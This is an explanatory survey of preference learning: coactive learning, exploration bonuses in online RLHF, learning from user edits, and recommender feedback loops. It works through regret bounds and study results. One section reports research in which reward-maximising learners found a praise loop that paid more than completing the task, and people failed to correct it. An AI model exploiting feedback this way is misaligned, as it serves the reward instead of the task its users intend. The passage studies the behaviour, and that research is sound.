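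A program explores when it shows the user options it has little information about, even if others currently look better, to learn how much she likes them. This can help the user who stopped at option 2 in a row of six when option 6 was the best. Suppose the program estimates that option 2 is worth 5, give or take 0.5, and that option 6 is worth 4, give or take 4. If it adds each margin to the estimate, option 2 scores 5.5 and option 6 scores 8. It therefore shows her option 6, even though its estimate is lower, and she finds it is worth 9.

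Ou and colleagues' experiment on response formats used programs of this kind. For the first four rounds, the programs spread the settings across the whole range regardless of people's answers, so a person's first reactions could not confine the search to one area. But the program for photographs could adjust only brightness, contrast, saturation, colour temperature and tint, so even a thorough search of these settings could not reveal that someone wanted the picture cropped.

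Ou and colleagues identify two other difficulties. The method needs many comparisons, which take time and effort. It also assumes that the user has one fixed preference. If she starts by wanting natural colours and then comes to prefer a warmer version, the program treats the conflict between her earlier and later answers as noise. So the method is better suited to people who know what they like when they see it than to people who are still making up their minds.

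In *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Designing Interaction Techniques*, Chan, Dudley and colleagues (2022) compared an optimiser with people searching by themselves. They asked 40 novice designers to tune a virtual hand so that reaching for distant objects in virtual reality was fast and accurate. Four settings controlled how far the hand stretched and how the controller vibrated near a target.

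Half of the designers used sliders to try whatever designs they liked for up to an hour. The others tested 40 designs that the optimiser proposed, the first ten random. They then picked three of the designs that no other had beaten on both speed and accuracy.

| Average | Designer in charge | Optimiser in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Designs tried | 271 | 40 |
| Time spent | 52 minutes | 78 minutes |
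| Overshoot past the target | 2.2 cm | 1.5 cm |
| Time to reach a target | 1.12 seconds | 1.19 seconds |

The optimiser's designs were significantly more accurate, and the difference in speed was not significant. Although the designers in charge tried almost seven times as many designs, the optimiser's 40 designs reached more of the 16 regions into which the researchers divided the range of possibilities. Six of the 20 designers in charge described something like anchoring, and some said they had spent most of their time on fine-tuning. Hill-climbing behaves this way, taking many small steps around an early design.

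Designers led by the optimiser felt less in control than those who directed their own search. They gave much lower ratings for how far they had directed the design and how far the result was their own. They also felt less able to express themselves, but found the work less mentally demanding. The two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction with their designs or confidence that these were the best. Chan and colleagues conclude that an optimiser can help novices when a sense of control is not critical.

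The comparison favours the optimiser in two respects. The designers who used it worked 50 per cent longer and completed 40 full tests of 36 targets each, compared with about 12 in the other group. The final scores came from the designers' own performance, so practice may explain some of the gain in accuracy. The optimiser also worked from measured speed and accuracy rather than from anyone's preferences. Someone choosing the colours of a photograph can't provide such measurements, and her answers may change during the search.

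### Fixation on generated designs

Users of image generators and chatbots search in a similar way, by describing what they want, seeing a draft and asking for changes. Designers have long known that seeing an example can lead people to reuse its features without looking for a different approach. They call this design fixation.

Generated examples can have this effect too. *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026) describes an experiment in which designers who saw AI-generated images became more fixated than a comparison group and produced fewer ideas, with less variety and originality.

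Seeing good examples also has benefits. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) reviews research on design contests and reports that contests that let people see the leading entries produce better entries on average than contests that keep entries hidden, but the entries are much less original. Starting from a good draft may therefore suit a user who wants something decent and conventional. The studies measured originality and variety, so they do not show how often a fixated user misses a design she would have preferred.

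Some design tools try to widen the search by offering features to vary, such as mood or level of detail. According to *FocusGen* (2026), many of these tools take the features from the user's own words, so they leave out anything she has not thought of. The laptop shopper would get sliders for price but none for weight. *FocusGen* adds other views with a simulated focus group of AI personas. The personas could point out something she overlooked, but they may also raise points that don't matter to her.

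Another obvious remedy is to show several drafts at once, but according to *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (2026), researchers have paid less attention to how seeing drafts together affects which one people pick.

### Uncovering a preference or creating one

Suppose the student asks for a place less than 10 minutes away after the tool suggests option 4. The log of her session would not show why. She may have early lectures and not have known that 600 francs could rent a place so close, in which case she learned this from the suggestion and asked for something she already cared about. Or option 4 may only have made 17 minutes look long by comparison, and she would have asked for a balcony if the tool had suggested a place with one.

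A researcher could tell these cases apart by suggesting places close to the university to one group of students and places with balconies to another, then having everyone review the whole list. If suggestions only uncover preferences, the two groups should make similar choices. If suggestions create them, each group should choose the kind of place it was first shown more often than the other group does.

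The FlatFinder study can't answer this question, because all 40 students had used the version with suggestions before they reviewed the list. Some may have judged the whole list by standards they had picked up from the suggestions.

The rents of the flats they chose are ambiguous too. On average, students chose flats costing 570 francs with suggestions and 532 without. Viappiani and colleagues interpret the higher rent as a sign of satisfaction, reasoning that people pay more only for something they like better. But the suggestions could also have steered students towards more expensive flats. A student who asks for a low rent will see suggestions that cost more than the best candidates, because flats that cost no more would already be among the candidates. Yet in the first search, students with suggestions chose cheaper flats than students without, at 527 francs compared with 587, which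 steering alone does not easily explain.

A preference that began with a suggestion can still be a considered one. If the student compares nearby places with places that have balconies and still wants to live close by, it does not matter that a suggestion prompted the preference. She is worse off if she would have preferred a place with a balcony but never saw one because the search had already narrowed to nearby places.

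This is harder to check with generated designs because there is no complete list to review. *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* warns that researchers who design with people in this way may mistake the model's contributions for the person's own preferences. For example, a patient might ask for a screen to track her sleep, and the model might add a daily score she never mentioned. If she asks for larger text and then approves the result, a researcher could conclude that she wants the score, although she may only have left it in. The researcher could check by showing her an equally finished version without the score and asking which she would keep, or by starting other patients from a draft without it and seeing how many ask for one.

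## Learning from small improvements made by the user

In coactive learning, the system proposes a solution, the user returns a somewhat better one, and the system learns from the difference. For example, when a patient enlarges the text on a generated screen, the program can compare its version with hers, which she presumably prefers, though it may still be far from ideal.

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) introduced the method and pointed out that users can correct a system without meaning to. If a search engine lists pages A, B, C and D and the user clicks only B and D, the engine can treat B, D, A, C as her improved version. A better ranking probably exists, but the engine now has one that she would have preferred to the original.

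### From a correction to new weights

The system describes each option by its features, which are measurable properties such as price, and gives every feature a weight. To estimate an option's utility, it multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. It proposes the option with the highest estimate. After a correction,

new weights = old weights + features of the user's version − features of the proposal.

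Suppose a company's travel program can offer an employee the same three flights for every trip: one stop for €200, direct for €300, and direct for €600. The program describes each flight by two features, the number of stops and the price in hundreds of euros, and both weights start at 0.

| Trip | Program proposes | She changes it to | New weight on stops | New weight on price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
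| 1 | One stop, €200 | Direct, €300 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | Direct, €600 | Direct, €300 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | One stop, €200 | Direct, €300 | −2 | −1 |

Her first correction removes a stop but adds €100, so the program infers that she dislikes stops and, wrongly, that she likes high prices. It therefore proposes the €600 flight for her second trip. Her second correction reverses that mistake but makes the program give too much weight to low prices. After the third correction, the direct flight at €300 scores −3, the flight with a stop −4 and the €600 flight −6. The program then proposes the flight she wants, without her having to put a number on how much a stop bothers her.

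### How large the corrections must be

Shivaswamy and Joachims call feedback α-informative if each correction closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the proposal and the best option:

utility of correction − utility of proposal ≥ α × (best utility − utility of proposal).

If the best option is worth 10 to the user, the proposal is worth 4 and α is 0.5, her correction must be worth at least 7. If she returns an option worth 6, she falls short by 1. Writing ξ for this shortfall, they prove that after T rounds

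average regret ≤ (average ξ)/α + 2R‖w\*‖/(α√T).

Here w\* is the list of the user's true weights, and ‖w\*‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. R is an upper limit on the length of any option's list of features. If ‖w\*‖ = R = 1, α = 0.5, and the user never falls short, then her average regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 0.04, on a scale where utilities run from −1 to 1. Halving this bound on regret takes four times as many rounds.

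The proof multiplies each learned weight by the matching true weight and adds up the results. Each correction raises this total by exactly the utility that the user gained from it. The total cannot exceed the length of the learned weight vector times the length of the true one, ‖w\*‖. Because the system always proposes the option it rates highest, a correction never pushes the learned weights further in the direction they already point, so their length after T rounds is at most 2R√T. The user's gains therefore add up to at most 2R‖w\*‖√T. If each gain is at least a fraction α of her regret in that round, her total regret is bounded too.

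No algorithm can beat the 1/√T rate in every case. Shivaswamy and Joachims construct a sequence of requests where each request involves a new feature and the system's first guess about that feature is always wrong. The average regret is then 2/√T, even though the user always returns the best option. This example needs as many features as rounds. In *Coactive Learning*, a longer treatment, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015) note that a system can do better if it faces only a limited set of different requests.

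The guarantee assumes that the user's utility is a weighted sum of features the system already knows, and that her weights stay the same. It also assumes the system can find the option it rates highest of all possible options. The assumption about corrections is the most demanding, because it compares each correction with the best option anywhere. The user who stopped at option 2 in the row of six, with a regret of 4, would return no correction. With α = 0.5, the assumption requires a gain of 2, so ξ is 2 each time the system proposes option 2. Dividing by α gives 4, her entire regret, so the inequality still holds but no longer guarantees any improvement.

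Shivaswamy and Joachims used real clicks to test whether users' corrections improve a ranking. They took records of 16 students who had each answered ten questions with Google, and moved every result a student clicked to the top of the list. According to five other people who judged the relevance of the results, the new ranking was better for about 60 per cent of queries, worse for about 10 per cent and equally good for the rest. Clicks remained informative when students unknowingly received Google's top ten results in reverse order. This supports the idea that clicks reveal improvements, but the judges' view of relevance may differ from the students', and the result does not establish how much of the gap to the best ranking a user typically closes.

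In the simulations with film ratings, regret fell towards zero when the weighted sum fitted the simulated users' utilities exactly. When the feedback came from people's recorded ratings, which no set of weights fits perfectly, regret levelled off above zero.

### When both sides make only local changes

A dispatcher who plans delivery routes every morning cannot work out the best route through dozens of stops, and her program may be unable to find it either. Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, extend the method to such cases. They make three assumptions:

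1. The program's proposal is locally optimal by its own estimate. No single change available to the expert would raise the estimated utility.
2. Every change the expert makes raises her true utility by at least κ, the smallest gain worth her effort.
3. Whenever she changes a proposal, the program rates her final version lower than its own.

The third assumption can fail, because a series of changes may lead to a version that the program also rates higher. The program can then learn from an earlier version in the series. At least one is suitable, because the first assumption ensures that the program did not already favour her first change. In that case, the bounds below count only her changes up to the version the program learns from, so her total effort may be greater.

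They measure effort by the number of changes she makes. The plain method, called a perceptron, uses the same update as the travel program. A cost-sensitive version multiplies the update by the number of changes, so that it learns more from proposals that needed a lot of work. Over T problems, the average number of changes per problem is at most

plain: 2R‖w\*‖/(κ√T)

cost-sensitive: 4R²‖w\*‖²/(κ²T).

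With R and ‖w\*‖ equal to 1, κ = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the limit is 0.2 changes per problem (2,000 in total) for the plain method and 0.04 (400 in total) for the cost-sensitive method. With the cost-sensitive method, the expert would never make more than 400 changes, however many problems followed. But the plain method has the lower limit when there are fewer than 400 problems.

If the expert sometimes misjudges her own improvements, the limit for the plain method rises by her average misjudgement divided by κ. An average error of 0.01 adds 0.1 changes per problem, and more practice does not remove these extra changes.

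Goetschalckx and colleagues regard effort as arguably more relevant than regret, and it may be for a dispatcher who already has decent routes and little time. But effort falls to zero when she finds no worthwhile local improvement, which can happen far from the best solution. If the program proposes option 2 in the row of six, the user makes no changes, so the program doesn't update its weights and proposes option 2 again. Each time, her recorded effort is zero and her regret is 4.

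Even with perfectly learned weights, the program's own search may stop at option 2. The threshold κ can also stop a user before she reaches even a local optimum. If κ is 0.1 and a dispatcher could improve a route through ten successive changes worth 0.09 each, she makes none of them and misses a total gain of 0.9.

Goetschalckx and colleagues ran experiments on four kinds of problem and reported the effort needed in each. In path planning, the program had to travel between opposite corners of a seven-dimensional cube, which it could do in 5,040 ways. It looked two steps ahead, and a simulated expert then reordered any three consecutive moves if this gained at least 0.1. The cost-sensitive method needed the least effort. But the expert searched differently from the program, so she would have had changes to make even if the program had used her exact weights.

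The travelling-salesperson problem is to find the lowest-cost round trip through a set of points, here 20. Both the program and the simulated expert improved a tour by removing two links and reconnecting it in the lowest-cost way. The cost-sensitive method again did best. It also did best in a second version of each task, where the expert cared about some features that the program had no access to, so no weights could bring her effort to zero.

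The cost-sensitive version was less reliable in the other two domains. With four salespeople and 40 points, it did best when some features were hidden and worst when none were. The researchers suspect that the first few problems, which needed many changes, had too much influence on its weights. In the last domain, ranking web pages, the plain method did best, but the cost-sensitive version did almost as well once the researchers limited the expert to 5 to 15 changes per query.

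No human expert corrected a solution in any of the four domains. People had rated the relevance of the web pages, but a program used their ratings to decide which pages to swap. Real dispatchers may overlook changes worth far more than κ, or make changes out of habit.

### Asking for the reason behind a correction

A correction can also expose a missing feature. Suppose the employee replaces one direct €300 flight with another. Both have the same price and number of stops, so no weights on those features can explain the change. In coactive critiquing, the program would ask her why she made it. If she says that the first flight leaves at five in the morning, the program adds departure time to its features and learns a weight for it.

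In *Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2017), the system asks the user for a reason whenever no set of weights on the known features would rank every correction above the proposal it replaced. This saves the user from explaining every change, but it misses errors when the wrong weights happen to fit the corrections. The customer who kept choosing heavy cameras for their viewfinders would never be asked, because a preference for heavy cameras would fit those choices too. A user who contradicts herself by mistake could be asked after every correction, although the researchers did not see this in their tests.

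Their regret bound adds a term, η, to the bound for coactive learning. η is the part of each gain that comes from features the program lacks. If a new flight is worth 3 more to the employee and 2 of that comes from the departure time, which the program doesn't consider, η is 2. Regret may not approach zero if such gains keep occurring, so the bound depends on users naming the features that matter most.

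Teso and colleagues first tested the method on 20 simulated users with preferences about 50 rectangles on a grid. The program started with two features and took 41 rounds to bring the median user's loss to zero, by which time it had about 30 features. An ordinary coactive learner that started with all 50 features needed only 11 rounds, but learners with 80 per cent of the features or fewer never reached zero. In a trip-planning task with ten Italian cities, the program with about 20 features eventually did about as well as an ordinary learner with about 75.

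The simulated users always gave true reasons, though not always the most important ones. Real people may give false reasons. Johansson and colleagues found that their subjects confidently explained choices they had never made. The theory also treats the user's preferences as fixed from the start, although the program's question may prompt her to form a new preference.

### Improving one part at a time

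Few people could usefully correct the furnishing plan of an entire hotel at once. *Decomposition Strategies for Constructive Preference Elicitation* (Dragone, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) splits such a task into parts. The program proposes furnishings for one room, the user improves them while the rest of the hotel stays fixed, and the program updates its weights and moves on to another room. Where rooms affect each other, it also shows the user relevant information about the others, such as how much of the budget is left.

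The guarantee concerns conditional regret, the utility she could still gain by changing only the current part. If each of her improvements gains at least a fraction α of this utility, the average conditional regret over T rounds shrinks with 1/√T, apart from an error term for features that several parts share. The program stops after two full passes in which she improves nothing. She then cannot make the hotel better by changing any single room, though changing two together might still improve it.

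Suppose two adjoining rooms are worth 5 to a user if both are blue, 8 if both are green and 2 if they differ. If both start blue, repainting either one alone lowers their value to her by 3, so she correctly approves each room as it is and the program stops. She never gets two green rooms, which would be worth 3 more to her. A designer who knew in advance that the colours had to match could avoid this by treating the two rooms as one part.

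The method did well with simulated users despite this risk. Dragone and colleagues measured regret over the complete design, which is the right test here. On a small grid problem, the method ended up about as good as coactive learning on the whole grid. With weekly training plans of 35 time slots, regret became very low within about 50 rounds, and with a hotel of 15 rooms, it fell to about a tenth of its starting value in around 100. Regret fell this far even though the hotel had features that linked every room, such as total cost, so the local optima in this task seem to have been fairly good. The simulated users always made a large enough improvement when one existed, whereas a tired person might approve a room too soon.

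### Edits to a language model's drafts

People often correct the drafts they get from AI writing assistants, which gives developers many improved versions. Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, had a language model infer a user's preferences from her edits and apply them to later drafts, to reduce how much she had to edit.

Developers can also retrain the model itself. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compare several ways of doing so. The model can learn to imitate the edited text, or to prefer it to the original draft. It can also learn to avoid drafts that need many edits, though they analysed this option only in theory. They tested the others on summaries and emails, with a second language model playing the user. In one condition its edits took account of all the user's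 preferences, and in the other only a random selection each time. The table shows the average number of edits per word of the draft after training, so lower is better:

| Training | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer it to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
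| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switch between the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Training a model to imitate the edited summaries helped a lot when the edits were complete, but hardly at all when they were partial. A partly edited text still has most of the draft's faults, and the model learns those too. The coactive update avoids this problem by learning only that the edited text is better than the draft, but with fully edited summaries it left the model worse than no training. Switching between the trained models according to how much editing each one's drafts needed was never the best method, but its largest gap from the best method was smaller than any other method's.

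Their theory assumes that from any draft, however poor, the user has some chance of writing the ideal version. Like α-informative feedback, this rules out users who can only reach versions close to the draft. The guarantee for imitation weakens as this chance shrinks. The guarantee for learning preferences does not depend on how large the chance is, but it requires the drafts in the training data to be varied enough that different ways of writing can be compared.

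Misra and colleagues expect users to make reasonably good edits because they need the text for their own purposes. They leave a study with people to future work, and the evidence from human writers is mixed. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers had to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Edits were much rarer and smaller than expected, so the researchers changed their planned analysis to record only whether a writer had edited at all. Writers who changed nothing may have found that the paragraph matched their opinion, or they may have settled for it. Because they were taking part in a study, the writers also had less at stake than someone emailing their boss.

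Starting from a draft can limit what people write. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) reports the criticism that users in Gao and colleagues' setup only edit summaries, when writing them from scratch might reveal more. It suggests that this could matter more for people than for simulated editors, but that making people write everything themselves would defeat much of the purpose of an assistant.

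Many people like to start from a draft. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), 58 participants said they would rather edit AI-generated text, and 20 said they would rather write without AI. On average, participants found editing somewhat less demanding. Those who preferred to write alone gave more weight to how original the drafts were, and the researchers suggest that dull content may put people off more than the work of adjusting the style. A user can correct a draft's tone in a few edits, but if its ideas bore her, she may write her own version elsewhere, and the assistant's log will never include the text she wanted.

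## When the learner only sees feedback on what it already does

Often a user would recognise the text she wants only on seeing it, so the assistant has to produce it first. In online RLHF, a language model writes replies, people or another AI model judge them, and training makes the approved kinds more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch. If the model never writes a certain kind of reply, it gets no feedback on how good that kind is.

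### A good reply that never appears

Suppose a student uses a chatbot that can explain things in three forms:

| Form | Worth to her | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| List of key points | 4 | 60% |
| Ordinary paragraphs | 6 | 39.9% |
| Worked example | 10 | 0.1% |

A worked example with a probability of 0.001 should appear about once in 1,000 replies. If the probability stayed at that level, the chance of seeing at least one in 1,000 replies would be 63 per cent.

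But her approvals change the probabilities. Suppose she judges replies in batches of 100. After each batch, training doubles the weight of the form she liked best and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100 per cent. When a batch contains no worked example, she approves of paragraphs, so paragraphs take a larger share and worked examples become rarer. The probability of a worked example falls to 0.07 per cent after one such batch and below 0.01 per cent after five. The chance that she sees one in her first 1,000 replies is 24 per cent, and it barely rises however many more she judges.

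Even if a worked example turns up in the first batch and she approves of it, its probability only doubles to 0.2 per cent, and the next batch will still contain no worked examples 82 per cent of the time. She will most likely end up with paragraphs and a regret of 4, even though she judged every reply accurately.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, argue that standard online RLHF tends to get stuck in this way because the model is trained only for high expected reward. Anything new has to come from random variation in its replies, and those replies cluster around local optima.

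Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that chance variation can be far too slow. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its aim is to make the average of

r(y) − λ log(π(y)/π₀(y))

as high as possible, where r(y) is the reward for reply y, and π(y) and π₀(y) are its probabilities under the new model and the starting model. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and λ sets its strength.

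Their example has only two possible replies, and the starting model hardly ever gives the better one. For any λ below about 0.087, they show that some starting model leaves online DPO at least 1/8 short of the best possible result for

½ exp(1/(8λ)) rounds,

with a probability that does not shrink as λ falls. That is 259 rounds at λ = 0.02 and about 134,000 at λ = 0.01. A weaker penalty lets the model keep a rare reply once people have approved of it, but does nothing to make the reply appear.

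### A bonus for unfamiliar replies

In DPO, the model's score for a reply is λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)), which is high if training has made the reply more likely. Training fits these scores to people's choices with the noisy-choice formula. If the student has only compared lists with paragraphs, a model that gives worked examples a very high score fits her answers as well as one that gives them a low score.

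Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, settles such ties in favour of the high score. In each round the program takes one reply from the current model and one from the starting model, and gets a judgement between them. It then looks for the model that minimises

c × Σ log π(y₀) − Σ log P(chosen over rejected).

The first sum runs over all the replies y₀ sampled so far from the starting model, and c sets the size of the bonus. The second sum is the ordinary DPO term, with P calculated from the scores.

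Suppose 100 replies from the starting model include no worked example. Raising the probability of worked examples from zero to 0.1 per cent, while reducing lists and paragraphs by the same proportion, lowers the first sum by 0.1. Raising the probability to 50 per cent lowers that sum by 69. The second sum doesn't change, because the student has made no comparisons involving worked examples. Training therefore makes worked examples more likely, and she soon sees one. If she likes it, her judgement supports the shift, and if she doesn't, her rejections accumulate in the second sum until they outweigh the bonus.

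Zhang and colleagues reach almost the same formula by another route. Their method, SELM, starts with a reward model and picks the one that maximises

fit to the judgements + c × (highest score it gives to any reply).

When two reward models fit the judgements equally well, the method favours the one that rates some reply more highly. If that reply is untested, the next round of feedback can show whether the high rating is correct. The researchers then rewrite the formula so that the language model itself provides the scores.

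Neither bonus measures how uncertain the learner is. Zhang and colleagues avoid measuring this because the usual approximation requires training several reward models and seeing where they disagree. The drawback is that XPO's bonus also favours gibberish that the starting model never wrote, and only a judgement can distinguish that from a good worked example.

### What the bonus is known to achieve

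Xie and colleagues prove that XPO's shortfall from the best possible result after T rounds is, leaving out slowly growing factors, at most a constant times

√(C × log N / T),

where N is the number of models that training could choose from. C measures how well a single mix of replies could cover everything those models might write. In the student's case, a model that always writes worked examples does so 1,000 times as often as the starting model, but only three times as often as an even mix of the three forms. Guarantees for methods without deliberate exploration depend on a number like 1,000, while XPO's depends on the 3. The program does not need to know the even mix.

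For free text, C could still be enormous, since there are many more than three ways to write a reply. C also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The proof assumes that people's choices follow the noisy-choice formula, so it doesn't cover a steady bias in those choices. It also assumes that training finds the lowest value of the objective, but the objective is no longer convex once the bonus is added, so training can stop at a local optimum. Xie and colleagues expect training to get harder as λ shrinks, and exploration matters most when λ is small.

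They tested XPO on a language model with 8 billion parameters, in three rounds of training. Another AI model supplied the judgements. The table shows win rates on two chat benchmarks, where the starting model scored about 9 on both:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, without bonus | 23.3 | 23.7 | 27.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, with bonus | 22.1 | 24.7 | 29.4 |
| Arena-Hard, without bonus | 19.2 | 20.1 | 24.9 |
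| Arena-Hard, with bonus | 18.7 | 23.2 | 27.2 |

By the end, the bonus had added about 2 points. Xie and colleagues warn that repeating the training with a different random seed can change such scores by 3 to 4 points, so the gain may be noise. The gain appeared only after the first round, as expected if exploration takes time to help. They also compared XPO with a model whose developers had generated eight replies per prompt and trained on the best and worst. XPO used a quarter as many replies and scored 2 points lower on AlpacaEval and 4 points higher on Arena-Hard.

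SELM raised the AlpacaEval scores of two starting models by 16 and 12 points, again with an AI model as the judge. Much of the gain could come from ordinary preference training on this data, which the starting models had not had. Zhang and colleagues also report that SELM beat repeated DPO in direct comparisons.

Benchmark scores can rise for several reasons, so higher scores do not show whether the bonus led to a kind of reply that ordinary training would have missed. A more direct test would start with a model that rarely writes a kind of reply users are known to like, and count how many judgements each method needs to find it.

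### Praise that depends on what came before

A learner can also go wrong on behaviour that people do judge, because they often compare it with what the learner usually does. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) had people train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. In the first two rounds the dog either crossed them, took a safe detour, or took the shortest safe route. In the third round every dog took the detour. The trainers rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50:

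| What the dog did before | Average rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Crossed the squares | +9.8 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 |
| Took the shortest safe route | −10.8 |

The researchers propose that such ratings resemble what reinforcement learning calls the advantage:

advantage = value of this action − value of what the learner does at present.

If the student gave feedback in this way, her rating of paragraphs would change even though she always values them at 6. She would rate them +2 while the chatbot always wrote lists, 0 once it always wrote paragraphs, and −4 once it always wrote worked examples.

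A learner that treats each rating as a fixed measure of an action's worth will misinterpret the change. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with TAMER, an earlier method of this kind. They trained a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rewards in quick succession, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it once. The robot then drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier bursts, so TAMER had lowered its estimate for staying still below its estimate for moving.

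Their own method, COACH, treats the feedback as an advantage and applies it directly to the learner's behaviour:

change in settings = η × f × ∇π(a)/π(a).

Here f is the feedback on action a, η is the learning rate, and ∇π(a) is the direction in which to change the learner's settings to make that action more likely. Dividing by π(a) compensates for rare actions getting feedback less often. Even faint praise makes an action more likely, while no feedback leaves the behaviour unchanged.

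COACH converges to a local optimum if the feedback, on average, equals the advantage plus an amount that is the same for every action in a given situation. This may not be the best option overall. In the earlier row of six options, a program that can change its proposal by only one position at a time will stay at option 2, worth 5, because the options on either side get feedback of −2 and −1. It never proposes option 6, which would get +4.

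The dog experiment supports the idea of relative feedback better than it supports the exact formula. When a dog repeated its usual detour, the advantage of its first step was zero, yet trainers rated it −18.3. This would be harmless if trainers would have rated every other first step below its advantage by the same amount, but these dogs always took the same first step, so we can't tell.

One of the researchers also used COACH to teach a robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. This trainer knew how the method would use the feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to Minecraft, with a program that learns from raw pixels.

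### A loop that earns more than finishing

People's praise can also add up to a reward for never completing the task. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs on a grid of nine squares. A path runs from the bottom left corner up the side and along the top to a house in the top right corner. The other four squares are garden, which the dogs should avoid. People rated single moves on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding at −0.5 and praise at +0.5.

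Suppose an owner praises each correct move, including leaving the garden, and scolds each wrong one. A dog can then walk this loop:

| Move | Feedback |
|---|---|
| Up the path | +0.5 |
| Up the path | +0.5 |
| Right, towards the house | +0.5 |
| Down into the garden | −0.5 |
| Down through the garden | −0.5 |
| Left, back to the start | +0.5 |
| Total | +1.0 |

Walking straight home takes four moves and earns three praises and a treat, for a total reward of 2.5. If the dog has ten moves, it can walk one loop and then go home, which earns 3.5. A dog with no time limit that cares about later rewards and only wants to maximise its total would keep walking in circles.

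The participants' actual ratings of these six moves added up to +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39. About nine in ten also thought that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. They apparently hadn't noticed that their feedback made the loop attractive. Each rating makes sense as a comment on one move, but the total does not measure how well the dog did the task.

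A follow-up, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), tested whether people correct this once a learner exploits it. Over ten simulated days, 180 people trained programs that looked like dogs. Some programs maximised their total reward, while others took each rating as evidence about which move the teacher wanted. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the second kind learned to complete the task reliably. People training reward-maximising programs did not reduce their praise for the intermediate moves any more than people training the other kind did.

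In simulations, all of the programs could learn the task from a teacher who gave a large reward only for entering the house and punished wrong moves. The human teachers seem to have failed because the programs used praise in a way the teachers did not intend.

More exploration can make this problem worse, because a program that tries more routes is more likely to find the loop. Some of the reward-maximising programs started with optimistic estimates of untried moves, much like the optimism XPO applies to untried replies. People had less success with these than with programs that started with neutral estimates, both in this experiment and in a repeat without random moves.

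People do reduce their praise once a dog performs well. In two experiments where researchers programmed the dogs' improvement in advance, the loop was worth +0.67 on average after two perfect days and +0.19 after seven, which was not significantly different from zero. But a dog that has found the loop never has seven perfect days. People may also be generous by default. *Reinforcement learning with human teachers* found that untrained people teaching a simulated robot gave positively biased feedback.

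A designer can remove the incentive by making the feedback cancel, like the hallway bonus and penalty in Skalse and colleagues' work. If the penalty for each step away from the house equalled the reward for a step towards it, any loop would add up to zero. Alternatively, the designer can leave people's habits alone and change the response model so that the learner treats praise as information about a move instead of a reward to collect.

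### Recommendations that narrow

Recommender systems also learn mostly from reactions to what they already show. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model what happens if the user's interests respond to the recommendations as well. In their simulation, a system shows a user five items at a time. She clicks an item with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−μ)),

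where μ is her interest in it. For a typical self-reinforcing item, a click raises her interest by a small step, at most 0.01, and ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount.

If her interest in cooking videos is 1, she clicks 73 per cent of them, and each one she sees raises her interest by 0.46 of a step on average. If her interest in history is −1, each history video she sees lowers it by the same amount on average. A small initial difference therefore keeps growing, and a system that shows whatever she likes best speeds this up.

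Jiang and colleagues compared five ways of choosing the items. Four of them soon showed only the five items with the strongest self-reinforcement. Systems given her exact interests or the exact size of these steps drove her interests to extremes fastest, so better predictions made the problem worse. Two methods that explore were slower, and choosing at random was slowest, though it too would eventually have the same effect.

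Exploration does not always slow the process, because adding random choices to an accurate system can help it find the most self-reinforcing items sooner. A more dependable remedy in the model is to keep adding new items and limit how often each one appears. With five places to fill and a limit of 20 showings per item, the system needs a new item every four rounds, and no item can shift her interest by more than 0.2.

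These results come from theory and artificial data, and they depend heavily on the assumption that clicking on something increases a user's interest in it. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of the film site MovieLens that found recommendations narrowing over time, but also studies of online news that found evidence against such effects. Even where recommendations narrow, the log cannot show whether the user has lost interest in history or would enjoy it again if the system offered it.

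### What exploration costs the user

To find out whether a user likes an unfamiliar output, a system has to show it to her, and most unfamiliar outputs are worse than what she already gets. Suppose her usual reply is worth 6 to her, one in 20 unusual styles is worth 10, and the rest are worth 2. If the chatbot tries unusual styles at random, it will show her 19 bad replies on average before a good one. Each bad reply is worth 4 less than her usual one, so she loses 76 in total. Each reply in the good style is worth 4 more than usual, so she makes up the loss after 19 of them. That is reasonable for a student who uses the chatbot daily, but not for someone with a single question.

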